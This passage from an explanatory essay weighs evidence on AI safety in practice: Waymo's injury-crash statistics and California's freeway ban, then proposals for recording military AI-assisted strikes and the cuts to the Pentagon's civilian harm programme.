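Self-driving cars are a useful case because their outcomes are easy to define and have been counted. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the 82% reduction that Fortune reported in November 2026, equivalent to 841 fewer crashes.

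The figures are Waymo's own, but the result seems robust. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, made an independent comparison for an earlier period, with about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would typically report.

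The choice of alternative matters more for individual cities. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own cars had similar rates in both, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The reductions differ mostly because the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, after Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. IIHS, which also counted less serious crashes, found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco.

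The human drivers in these comparisons also include people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. They are a fair benchmark for the effect on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi needs a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data exist for that comparison. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, so their rides add car journeys, however safe.

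On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of its cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and fixes. Another car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's motor vehicle department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

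The department could not have detected the problem from the 82% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes, and the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Even if one of the cars had struck a road crew and killed five workers, the total would have risen only from about 182 injury crashes to 183, and the reduction would still have been 82%.

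Incident records can catch such a problem early, especially in a fleet whose cars all run the same software and so are likely to repeat the same mistake. But they can't show how common a problem is unless someone also records exposure, such as the miles driven. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS found that Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Cruise, a former competitor, had 50. Since only Waymo publishes its mileage, nobody can tell from those numbers which company's cars were safer.

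California used both kinds of evidence sensibly. It suspended the kind of driving that had gone wrong but left the cars on city streets, where removing them would probably lead to more injuries, judging by the average.

### War

No army will choose at random which strikes use AI, and even the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is classified, as Shabibi notes. Who died is also often disputed. After the American military rejected a claim from Barakat, the Syrian labourer who lost an arm in the 2019 raid, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

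However, an army could give a second, independent review to a random sample of targets, such as a tenth of the 13,000 in a campaign like the one in Iran. If 13 of those 1,300 targets were wrong, there would be roughly another 117 wrong targets among the rest. Nobody would lose any protection they already had, and if the reviewers used fresh information, the commander would learn the error rate before most of the strikes.

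Sampling strikes would be a bad way to count deaths, because a few strikes can cause most of them. American strikes in Yemen in the spring of 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). A random tenth of the strikes would have had only a 19% chance of including at least one of those two.

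That is an argument for recording every strike. These entries would answer many of the questions that the cases from Gaza, Somalia and Iran leave open:

| Entry for each strike | What analysts could work out |
|---|---|
| Whether software suggested or ranked the target | Whether strikes with AI harm more civilians than similar strikes without it |
| Age of the newest image or report behind the target | Whether old records lead to more mistakes, as in Minab |
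| How sure commanders had to be, and how many civilian deaths the rules allowed | How much harm comes from the rules and how much from the software |
| Civilian deaths expected beforehand and found afterwards | Whether the estimates are too low |
| Targets that reviewers rejected | Whether human review stops anything |

If planners expected an average of 0.5 civilian deaths per strike over 200 strikes, they expected 100 deaths in total. If investigators later counted 250, the estimates were far too low, even though no single strike would have proved it.

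Such records would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because commanders might use AI mostly for hurried strikes, which would be more dangerous with or without it. Analysts would therefore have to compare strikes of similar urgency. Armies would object that the entries reveal how they find people, but they could give the full records to inspectors with security clearance and publish only totals after a delay, since an enemy learns little from the number of targets that reviewers rejected last year.

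### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan of August 2022 set out 133 actions, including building a shared database with a standard way of reporting civilian harm. By February 2025, developers had completed three of the database's five planned test releases, and first use was due that October (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026), but the Army then stopped funding it.

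Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who considered the focus on civilians "woke", had asked his top commanders in early 2025 how far to cut the programme. Defense One reports that he offered three options and that nine commanders chose the mildest, a 65% cut in staff. Two others wanted no cut. Central Command argued that losing its team would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant.

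Hegseth cut the programme much further than the commanders advised. By the start of the Iran war, its workforce had shrunk from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people but had only one. Accounts differ on whether it had started with ten or 16. The cuts saved little by military standards, as the programme had cost about $80 million a year.

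The loss of the database directly limited what anyone could measure. In May 2026, the commander of the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have been used to do this. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Faster assessments are of limited value if nobody has kept the records they should draw on.

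The cuts may have led to more deaths. The strike on the school in Minab came after them, and a larger team might have found the old note about the building. But new wars and looser rules came in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the cuts' effect. The programme was also struggling before the cuts. The inspector general found slow hiring, poor tracking and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to settle who was responsible for each action. A former head of harm assessments at the centre thought this criticism missed the point and called the report a "whitewash" of the cuts.

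A partial revival is possible. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, and the commanders supported him. Yet *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation when allied governments met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group. The 70 staff would also need somebody to finish the database. Without it, they would be investigating one strike at a time and couldn't tell how typical each one was.
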